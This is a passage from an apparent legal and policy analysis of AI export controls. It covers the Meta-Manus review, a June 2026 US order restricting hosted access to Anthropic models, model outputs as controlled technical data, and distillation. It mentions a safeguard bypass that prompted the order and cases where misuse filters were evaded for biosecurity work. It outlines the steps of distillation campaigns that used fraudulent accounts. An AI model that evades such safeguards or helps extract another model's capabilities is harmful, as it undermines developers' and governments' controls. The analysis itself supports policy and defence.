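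The investment rules avoid both problems because they apply according to who will control the business. They cover indirect investments in China and acquisitions that give a foreign investor actual control of a company in fields such as key technologies. In the Meta-Manus deal, the buyer was American and the seller Singaporean, but the decision prohibiting the acquisition referred to the Manus "project" and did not name a company. Chambers takes this as a sign that officials saw the Beijing research, the move and the sale as one continuous matter. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, says the decision was probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under review measures that took effect in 2021.

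The Manus case therefore provides little evidence of what China counts as a technology export. But it shows that a government can stop an AI capability from passing to a foreign company without identifying a file that crossed a border or a person who read one.

It is less clear how much a government can recover this way. Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* that by June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus. In August Manus announced its return to independence and warned that some users might lose data, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). Handing back shares does not remove any knowledge that Meta's engineers may have gained from Manus's staff in the meantime.

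### Three international definitions

Parties to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions promise never to transfer these weapons to anyone. Under Article 2, transfer involves, "in addition to the physical movement" of the munitions into or out of national territory, the transfer of title (legal ownership) and control.

The convention's definition of transfer can be read in two ways. On the cumulative reading, a transfer requires physical movement, a change of title and a change of control, so an army that ships munitions to its own base abroad has not transferred them. On the alternative reading, either physical movement or a change of title and control is enough, so selling a stockpile to a foreign state would count even if the weapons stayed in the same warehouse. The cumulative reading seems closer to the wording, but the alternative better serves the convention's aim of ending the weapons'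 use. The convention also bans assistance, which may cover some acts that the cumulative reading leaves out.

The convention does not cover files, but its test is easy to apply to them by analogy. The unopened file has not been transferred on either reading, because it has not moved, the company still owns it, and the engineer can withdraw the colleague's permission.

The cumulative reading, which requires a change of title, would give a strange result if the company sent a copy of its model weights to a partner abroad. The contract could leave ownership with the company while the partner ran the model as if it owned it, and this would not count as a transfer. A title requirement fits munitions better, because a munition has one owner and selling it means giving it up.

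Article 2 of the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 defines "transfer" as export, import, transit, trans-shipment and brokering. The definition therefore covers brokers who arrange a sale between two foreign countries without ever owning or handling the weapons. Ownership matters mainly because the treaty exempts weapons that a state moves abroad for its own use and continues to own.

The Arms Trade Treaty covers conventional arms, from battle tanks to small arms, with some provisions on ammunition and parts. It does not cover technology on its own, so it does not apply to sharing a file. It also does not define "export". Even if governments extended the treaty to files, a state using the EU's definition would count making a file available as an export before anyone opened it, while a state using the US definition would not.

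Of the three, the Wassenaar Arrangement covers the subject matter closest to AI models. Its 42 participating states, which include the United States, the United Kingdom and most EU members but not China, agree on lists of conventional arms and dual-use items to control. It is not a treaty, and each state implements the lists through its own law. Wassenaar's definition of technology is close to the one in the EAR and covers technical data and technical assistance. The EU uses nearly the same definition, and the Commission's guide names Wassenaar as one of the sources of the EU's control list.

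Wassenaar members have agreed that controls should extend to intangible transfers, such as emails and conversations. Their 2006 best-practice guidelines encourage each state to determine in its own law what counts as an intangible export and when it occurs. Wassenaar therefore has no common rule for the unopened file, and two members that control the same technology can disagree about whether the engineer has exported it.

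| Regime | Triggering act | Must anything be seen, moved or owned? | The unopened file |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (EAR) | Sending an item abroad, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person | Moved or seen | Not yet an export |
| European Union | Transmitting abroad, or making available to someone outside the EU | No | An export, on a literal reading |
| United Kingdom | Transfer to an intended recipient overseas, or to someone overseas who controls access | Usually seen, but the licence should come first | Licence needed beforehand for group access, and advisable for individual access |
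| China, technology export | Transfer abroad through trade, investment or cooperation | No; assigning a patent is enough | Unclear |
| China, investment review | Foreign investor gains control of a business in a sensitive field | Control must change hands | Not covered |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Physical movement together with a change of title and control | Moved and owned, on the cumulative reading | Not a transfer, by analogy |
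| Arms Trade Treaty | Export, import, transit, trans-shipment or brokering | Usually moved; a broker need not own anything | Not covered |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | National law decides | National law decides | National law decides |

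## Hosted access as an export: the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to AI models for the first time. The order covered two Anthropic models that customers used over the internet while the weights stayed on the company's servers. BIS had previously advised that using software this way does not involve exporting it. The order lasted eighteen days and no court ruled on it, so whether such access legally counts as an export is still unsettled.

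### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had launched the models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, three days earlier, according to HEAL Security. Mythos is the company's most advanced model, and Fable is a version with extra safeguards for public use, as Gold explains in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. The safeguards block many requests related to cyberattacks, among other things. Soon after the launch, another company told the government that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Press reports identified the company as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

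Accounts of what happened next differ. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. CEPA, a policy institute, reports that Anthropic says it received a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details.

That evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent an is-informed letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Until further notice, the company needed a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including deemed exports, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

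Lutnick cited two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes:

- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports of any item subject to the EAR. BIS must find an unacceptable risk that the item will be diverted to military-intelligence uses or users in certain countries.
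- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR.

Lutnick cited the danger that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

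The licence requirement itself covered sending the model abroad, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States, but did not mention remote use. All of these were already exports, reexports or transfers under the EAR. An is-informed letter can require a licence for an export, but it does not change what counts as one. Anthropic could therefore have argued that it was free to keep serving foreign customers as long as the weights stayed in the United States.

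Testing that argument would have risked criminal penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) instead describes the letter as an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees.

### Shutdown, exemption and withdrawal

Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night and left its other models running. The company said it had seen the bypass used to find only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It did not think these findings justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

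Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, this time to the company's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that he wrote that safeguards were now good enough "to permit certain trusted partners to access the Claude Mythos 5 Model". The letter lifted the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

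The second letter is the clearest evidence that Commerce understood its order to treat access as an export. In it, Lutnick said that partners could "access" Mythos 5 and concluded that Anthropic therefore no longer needed a licence to "export" it to them.

Fable 5 remained blocked, although it was the version with more safeguards. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who the users were. Commerce could check a list of organisations that would use Mythos 5, but Anthropic had built Fable 5 for the general public.

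In return, Anthropic had promised to cooperate with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick did not elaborate, and this wording leaves unclear whether Anthropic had agreed to let the government delay a future release. He also reserved the right to change the scope of the licence requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

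Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a 30 June letter to Brown, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He cited BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Lutnick also posted that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He seemed to be describing approval of the product itself, whereas export officials usually approve a shipment to a particular recipient.

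### The government's case in three premises

The letters cite legal powers but do not explain how those powers apply to a customer who types questions into a hosted model. To cover such a customer, the government has to establish three things:

- The model is technology, or some other item, that the EAR control.
- Remote use of the model exports it or releases it to the user.
- The risk of diversion justifies a licence requirement for every foreign person.

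### Whether the model is controlled technology

Section 744.22(b) covers any item subject to the EAR, so the government has to show that the models are such items, but not that either was on the Commerce Control List.

Model weights are the best candidate for the controlled item. They fit awkwardly into the EAR's categories, but Rozenshtein regards them as the cleanest fit for export control, and according to the Harvard Law Review, access to them is probably a release of technology. Lutnick, however, named the models, not their weights. Mayer Brown says Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology.

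Under the EAR, technology must be needed to make or use some other item, and Mayer Brown objects that Lutnick never identified such an item. The definition does mention "models", but the firm says the word has been there since at least 1996, so it is very unlikely to refer to AI.

The government could reply that a model is just its weights and the program that runs them, so an order on the model includes the weights. This reply is fair and probably enough to show that Anthropic possessed something subject to the EAR. But it also makes the rest of the government's case harder, because the controlled item is then a file that customers never receive.

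Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic had a "plausible out" in the EAR's exemption for published software because so many people could use Fable 5. The exemption probably did not apply because subscribers to a hosted model never receive its weights. To claim the exemption, Anthropic would have had to argue that serving a model to the public amounts to distributing it, which is close to what the government needed to prove.

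### Whether remote use releases it

Most of the objections concern this premise. A customer sends a prompt over the internet and receives an answer, without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. Since 2016, the EAR have required that a release actually reveal technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to say that a model's reply does so. If a reply reveals neither, Commerce had no authority over foreign nationals who used the models inside the United States.

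For users abroad, the government can argue instead that Anthropic sent something out of the country. But only the model's answer leaves the country, and BIS found in its 2014 opinion that exchanging data with a program on a US server does not export the program. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on BIS's three cloud opinions and that all three were still on the agency's website at the end of June.

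OpenAI takes the same view of its own service. In *Inquiry Regarding Export Classification (ECCN / EAR99) for OpenAI API*, Pham quotes the support team's reply to a customer who asked for the API's export classification. OpenAI said that it provides a service and gives customers no copy of the models or weights, that services have no ECCN, and that providing a service is not an export or reexport under the EAR. The reply is not a formal legal opinion, but it follows directly from BIS's earlier advice.

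Harvard Law Review also compares hosted models with object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The government might argue that access to a model is a release because users can copy its abilities through distillation. But it is hard to see why the possibility of laborious extraction should make access to a hosted model a deemed export when it does not make sharing object code one.

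The comparison is even stronger in one respect, because a hosted user holds none of the program, unlike someone with object code, who holds all of it. However, the exclusion applies only to people in the United States, so it does not help a customer in Canada. The comparison also depends on how laborious distillation is, and the government could argue that it is easier than reverse engineering.

The government's best reply is that Congress gave BIS broad power to define exports. Harvard Law Review accepts that Congress appears to have ratified BIS's authority to count deemed exports as exports. If showing a document to a French engineer in California can be an export to France, BIS could perhaps treat remote use of a powerful model as an export too. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the government treats giving a user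 access to a capability, without possession of the technology, like sharing controlled technical knowledge.

This is a reasonable argument for changing the definition, which BIS has already done for some encryption software. But Commerce did not change the definition and instead wrote to one company. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted whether it already had that authority. Under the regulations as they stood in June 2026, the objectors have the better argument.

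The interim-control power in section 4817 does not solve this problem. It lets Commerce act before finishing a permanent rule, which helps when a new technology appears suddenly. But Harvard Law Review finds nothing in the statute that makes access an export, so an interim control would still apply only to acts that are exports on other grounds.

Commerce may not have followed the required procedure either. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public-notice process that they said section 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology. In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).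 He said is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the process used for licence applications. That may be a good answer for section 744.22, but it does not show that Commerce had properly identified the models as emerging technology.

The government's legal case is strongest for restricting Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein warned that even this restriction could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried officials. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 control but kept the public version of the model blocked. Commerce thus lifted part of the control where its legal case was strongest before it lifted the block on the public version, where its case was weakest.

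### Whether the risk justifies covering every foreign person

Lutnick used Section 744.22, which concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, to restrict people from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported cyber capabilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but says that a worldwide requirement on this ground is unprecedented.

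The government can point out that the provision is about diversion. An intelligence service in a listed country could open an account through a company in an unlisted country, and Anthropic had no reliable way of knowing its users' nationalities. A control limited to the listed countries would have been easy to evade.

This justifies some restrictions outside those countries, but probably not a worldwide one. The provision allows BIS to require a licence for "specific" exports, and every export to every foreign person is hard to describe as specific. The same reasoning would cover almost any useful online service that does not verify its customers' identities. BIS had narrower options, such as requiring Anthropic to check who its customers were, which is roughly how the 26 June exemption worked.

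Rozenshtein offers a preventive argument for the wider ban. If Anthropic's filters work, foreign customers cannot get dangerous answers, and the government has little reason to keep them out. If the filters fail, any customer might get dangerous answers, and officials cannot know in advance which customers will. It might then be sensible to cut off everyone until the company repairs the filters.

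Whether they had failed badly enough is a factual dispute. Sacks said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said that it, the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a method that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks. It also said that perfect resistance was probably impossible for any developer currently. If a single narrow failure justified a ban, no leading model could stay on the market.

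It also matters whether the failure gave users anything new. If other public models offer the same help, as Anthropic claims, blocking two of them does little to stop a foreign intelligence service from getting it. The government could answer that a sensitive capability is worth controlling wherever it appears, but then it would have to explain why it didn't restrict comparable models. The four members of Congress asked Commerce whether it had evaluated all models against the same standard.

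Hoefer mentions another possible motive for the order. According to a report, a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and officials feared it would copy the model. That concern would fit the military-intelligence provision much better than a flaw in Fable's filters. However, the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government never raised the issue.

Even if the danger was serious, the need to prevent it can justify requiring a licence for an export, but cannot make something an export. BIS decided in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and a ban based on answers the model might give in future relies on potential access. Mayer Brown suggests a narrower reading, that BIS was trying to control the models' offensive outputs without claiming authority over AI models in general. But Lutnick's letter did not identify any controlled outputs.

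Axios reported that the ban also weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies, who lost the models, and CEPA argued that it hurt defenders who use such models to find and repair flaws in their own systems. CEPA expects Chinese models with fewer safeguards to match Fable 5 within months. If that is right, the ban would have gained the government a short delay while harming its allies.

### Other legal routes

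Commerce could have put the models on the control list, which still had an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091. But enforcing that entry against one company would have contradicted BIS's policy of not enforcing it. The entry also covered only the weights, so it would not have settled whether customers receive them.

Mayer Brown suggests a new entry in the 0Y521 series, which BIS uses for items it wants to control before settling on a permanent classification. BIS could publish technical thresholds there, so that every developer would know which models needed a licence. This would be fairer and more predictable than private letters. But the list doesn't determine which acts are exports, so a developer could accept that its model was listed and still say that an API customer never receives it.

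Sanctions law avoids that difficulty because it can cover services directly. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president restrict various transactions in which foreigners have an interest, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions under the act. Harvard Law Review notes that OFAC's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services. For those services, the government does not need to show that any software or technology moved.

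But IEEPA has limits that the EAR lack. The Berman Amendment bars the president from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. The government would also need a suitable national emergency. One possibility, discussed in the Harvard Law Review, is the emergency declared in Executive Order 13873 to protect US information technology from foreign adversaries, but that order was designed for imports and requires agencies to decide which countries or people are adversaries. OFAC also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Sanctions would therefore suit a ban on serving customers in particular hostile countries better than a sudden ban on serving all foreigners.

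According to the Harvard Law Review, Commerce probably could not simply borrow OFAC's approach to cloud services. The two agencies act under different statutes, so a broad reading of "transaction" under one does not show that "release" is equally broad under the other.

### The lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and did not challenge it in court. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. Legion is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Its developers included Canadians working in Canada, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion said losing Fable 5 had caused it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, because it could not regain the ground it lost to competitors while the model was unavailable.

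Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary order to stop the government from enforcing it, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Legion argued the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and IEEPA. In its complaint, Legion disputed that cloud access is a release and argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials.

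The case could have been a fairly clear test of the order. Legion's developers were in a country closely allied with the United States, so the company could challenge both the idea that remote use is an export and the decision to apply a military-intelligence provision to people with no apparent link to the listed countries.

The court never ruled on these questions because Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after Commerce withdrew the controls (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, later said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Commerce can withdraw an is-informed letter at any time, so a future challenge could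 end the same way.

### What BIS has said since

Kessler's July testimony is the fullest explanation BIS has given since the order. He denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of "the dissemination of the model". Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests leading models, is responsible for such assessments. Kessler did not explain why letting customers query a hosted model counts as disseminating it.

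Kessler was clearer about how BIS might use the power again. Under an executive order from early June, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel a developer to take part. Kessler replied that developers who decline now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict how their models spread. The arrangement is still formally voluntary, but a developer that declines now has reason to expect an is-informed letter.

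At the government's request, OpenAI had already limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It said this arrangement should not become the long-term default. A developer can thus maintain that its API is not an export and still let the government influence who uses it.

BIS returned to remote access in its November 2026 rule, which mainly regulates the chips that customers use, though one part concerns models. The rule requires a licence when someone uses remote computing power above its threshold to train or supply models for companies from China and other restricted countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). "Supply" could include offering a hosted model, so a data centre abroad might need a licence to run one for Chinese customers.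 The licence would be for the use of the chips, so BIS could restrict that access without deciding whether the model had been exported to the customers.

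## Answers as exports: controlled information and distillation

A customer who queries a hosted model receives its answers but not the model. BIS accepted in 2014 that the data a hosted program returns could be controlled technology. That possibility matters more for a language model than for most programs, because people use it largely to get information, some of which the law may control. A customer who collects enough answers may also be able to train another model to do some of what the first one does.

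### When an answer is controlled information

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law covers a model's answers. The ITAR cover technical data, meaning information needed to design, develop, produce or operate a military item. Neither this definition nor the EAR's definition of technology depends on who created the information. A schematic for a missile guidance system is technical data whether an engineer or a model produces it.

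Rozenshtein applies this reasoning to the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. The EAR cover equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks, so answers that help someone develop or use such tools are arguably "technology" under the regulations. This theory avoids the government's main problem with hosted access, because the user clearly receives the answer even if nobody has released the weights. But it supports a licence requirement for particular answers and is much harder to extend to a whole model.

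The Law Reform Institute worked with an expert who used to analyse ITAR classifications for the State Department to test whether models can produce controlled information. According to Just Security, the institute asked models from four leading US developers plain questions about several categories of military items, without trying to get around their safeguards. Every model gave information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category. The institute did not build anything to check the answers, so some of this information may have been wrong.

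Much of what models say is already public, and published information is outside the EAR. Just Security gives three reasons why this exclusion won't cover every answer:

- A model can combine scattered sources or go beyond them, and so produce information that nobody has published.
- The ITAR's version of the exclusion is narrower. It depends on listed channels such as bookshops, libraries and university research, so information from an open website may qualify under the EAR but not under the ITAR.
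- Sending an answer to one user does not publish it.

The last point is correct but only matters if the information is new, since published information still counts as published when a model repeats it. The point about combining sources is strongest when the model works out something new. If an answer only gathers public facts, the government would have to argue that the arrangement is itself new information.

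### One question, two answers

Suppose BIS controls machine tools above a certain accuracy, along with the technology required to reach it. An engineer at a company in an allied state asks a US developer's hosted model how to make her company's machine more accurate. The machine falls short of the controlled accuracy.

The model's answer might cover the common sources of error and the usual remedies, as a university textbook does. This information is published, so the EAR do not apply to it, even though the engineer is abroad and got it from a model.

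Suppose instead that she uploads the company's drawings and test results, and the model works out an unpublished design change that takes the machine past the controlled level. That information is peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance, so it is probably "required" technology. Sending it to her is an export, and whether it needs a licence depends on her country, her employer and the use.

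She could ask both questions in the same words. To tell the answers apart, the developer would have to know what has been published, what the control list covers and whether the design change works. A change that fails is hard to call "required" for performance it doesn't achieve, but nobody may find out that it fails until the company has built the machine. Just Security says an expert may need hours to classify such information, whereas a model answers in seconds.

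The developer would also need to know each user's nationality and location, and users can lie about both. In Just Security's example, a transfer to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, the same transfer to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export, and the same transfer to a Russian in Russia may be prohibited entirely.

### Who exports the answer

Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with the authority to determine and control the sending of the item. Just Security argues that the developer of a closed model is the exporter because it decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. The foreign user is the recipient and so cannot also be the exporter.

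BIS's 2009 opinion that a cloud provider does not export its customers' results supports the opposite conclusion, but that provider supplied only computing power. In the machine-tool example, the customer supplies the drawings and the developer's model supplies the improvement. Just Security therefore seems to have the better argument about the improvement, although neither BIS nor the State Department has issued authoritative guidance on model outputs.

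The developer's own foreign employees raise the same issue. They may use internal models that are more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards, and giving one of them a controlled answer in the United States could be a deemed export. This is easier to manage because the developer knows who its employees are. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence companies already use. For an AI developer, such a plan would include logging conversations with internal models, screening staff and auditing compliance.

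### What the provider knows

A company can be civilly liable for an unlicensed export even if it did not know it made one. Just Security therefore argues that a developer would not automatically escape liability if a user tricked its model into giving controlled information. Knowledge still matters for end-use controls and for criminal penalties, which require a wilful violation. Officials can infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoids learning the facts.

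Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows some of what a provider can find out. In May 2026, the company's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The application described civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer its models. It banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days.

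Other cases got past the filters. One user had Anthropic's Claude model draft an entire grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the research aimed to weaken the virus, although the results could also help someone strengthen it. Another researcher worked on compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. The harmful ones derive from toxins on the control list of the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on chemical and biological items. Anthropic had designed its filter to stop novices from making known weapons, so it mostly did not block this work. The company concluded that filters cannot reliably identify intent in such research, and that only vetted users should have access to the most advanced biological capabilities.

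These investigations also affect the provider's legal position. Once Anthropic has linked a platform to a military institute, it can hardly claim ignorance if it recognises the platform again. A less careful competitor might never discover the link, although the rule on deliberate avoidance limits how much it can benefit from not investigating.

BIS could ask model providers to check customers who want help with sensitive subjects, using its November 2026 rule on remote computing as a template. According to National Law Review, BIS expects chip exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve this "red flag" before going ahead.

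Just Security proposes stricter expectations for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones for other dual-use information, taking into account what foreign models already offer. It argues that blanket refusals would make US models much less useful for ordinary research while Chinese competitors faced no comparable limits. The proposal is sensible policy, but it would not protect a developer under the current rules.

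### How distillation works

In distillation, no single answer needs to contain anything sensitive. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) calls the model being trained the "student" and the more powerful model that supplies the answers the "teacher". In outline, the procedure has four steps:

1. The distiller collects tasks of the kind it wants the student to perform.
2. The teacher answers them, preferably showing its reasoning.
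3. The distiller removes poor answers and turns the rest into training examples.
4. The student trains on these examples, and the distiller tests it on new tasks.

The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the student then learns from the graded attempts. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

Distillation can take only a few thousand answers. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, includes a 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

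### Anthropic's figures and the evidence for them

Anthropic has reported distillation on a much larger scale. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its September report covered seven laboratories and gave figures for five.

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
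|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not included | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not included | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not included | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | Not included | No figure |

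The September figures total about 190 million exchanges, but they cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to which laboratory relied on Claude most. Not every exchange became a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

Some laboratories got answers indirectly. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Checking Claude users' identities would not have stopped those purchases if the original users were legitimate.

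Restricting access seems to help. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not publicly available. Zhipu tried to distil the cyber capabilities of Fable, the public model with stronger safeguards, but gave up and turned to models it thought had weaker ones.

Other US companies have made similar accusations. OpenAI told members of a House committee in February that it had seen signs of continuing attempts by DeepSeek to distil US models, according to Defense One (2026). *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) notes that Google also disclosed distillation attacks that month. These reports make Anthropic's account more plausible, but all three companies compete with the laboratories they accuse.

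In April, the White House science office said in a memorandum, NSTM-4, that the government had information about industrial-scale distillation campaigns, mainly from China. The memorandum named no companies. The best independent evidence is the Reuters review, which found papers in which Chinese researchers and companies, including Alibaba, openly described how they trained models on answers from OpenAI's models. Those papers do not confirm Anthropic's figures or its claims about fraudulent accounts.

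There is also some indirect evidence that Chinese laboratories depend on distillation. Zhipu's next flagship model is behind schedule, and a person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). However, Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the improvements in its Kimi K3 model. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

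It is therefore well established that Chinese developers distil US models. Claims about the scale of the campaigns against Claude, and about who ran them, are based mostly on Anthropic's own statements.

### What a student gains and what it lacks

*The Distillation Game* (2026) trained copies of a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on step-by-step solutions from three commercial models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and another copy on questions and final answers alone. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the original model scored 0.76%, the copy trained on final answers scored 3.43%, and the copies trained on full solutions scored between 51.75% and 54.78%.

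The gains were much smaller on MATH, a harder set of problems. Training on final answers raised the score from 1.01% to 11.25%, and training on full solutions raised it to between 12.09% and 16.33%. The student seems to have learned to work through easy problems step by step without becoming good at hard ones. The small model's original GSM8K score was so low that distillation may have partly brought out abilities it already had.

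A provider can make distillation less effective by hiding the model's reasoning. Anthropic now has Claude show users a summary instead. In *The Distillation Game*, student models trained on summaries improved less than those trained on full reasoning, but they still improved somewhat. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) instead has the teacher model write its solutions in styles that make them worse training material.

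According to NSTM-4, as quoted by Asia Times, models from unauthorised distillation campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Reuters reports that distillation does not remove the need for advanced computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that distillation mainly affects post-training, which refines how a model performs specific tasks. A laboratory that uses distillation still has to build the model's basic capabilities in large pretraining runs or start from a model that already has them.

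Anthropic's most worrying claim is that a distilled model can help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic says its own research found this. Its explanation is that the teacher's general reasoning carries over to the distilled model without the teacher's safeguards. If this is right, a provider could block every dangerous answer and still help a distiller build a dangerous model. However, Anthropic has an interest in the claim because it wants stronger action against distillation, and the maths results do not test the claim.

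### The US response

Distillation is not illegal in itself, as the Reuters review notes, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to train competing models. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) thinks existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably not enough to deal with large, state-affiliated distillation campaigns.

Congress has considered a bill called the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 after an April session, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. It had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged the government to pass it.

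As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The distiller must also do at least one of the following:

- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials; or
- break terms of service that specifically prohibit using the model's answers to train another model.

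Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, pattern and timing. They would have to publish a list of attackers and decide whether to add them to the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive specified US items. The president could also block attackers' property in the United States.

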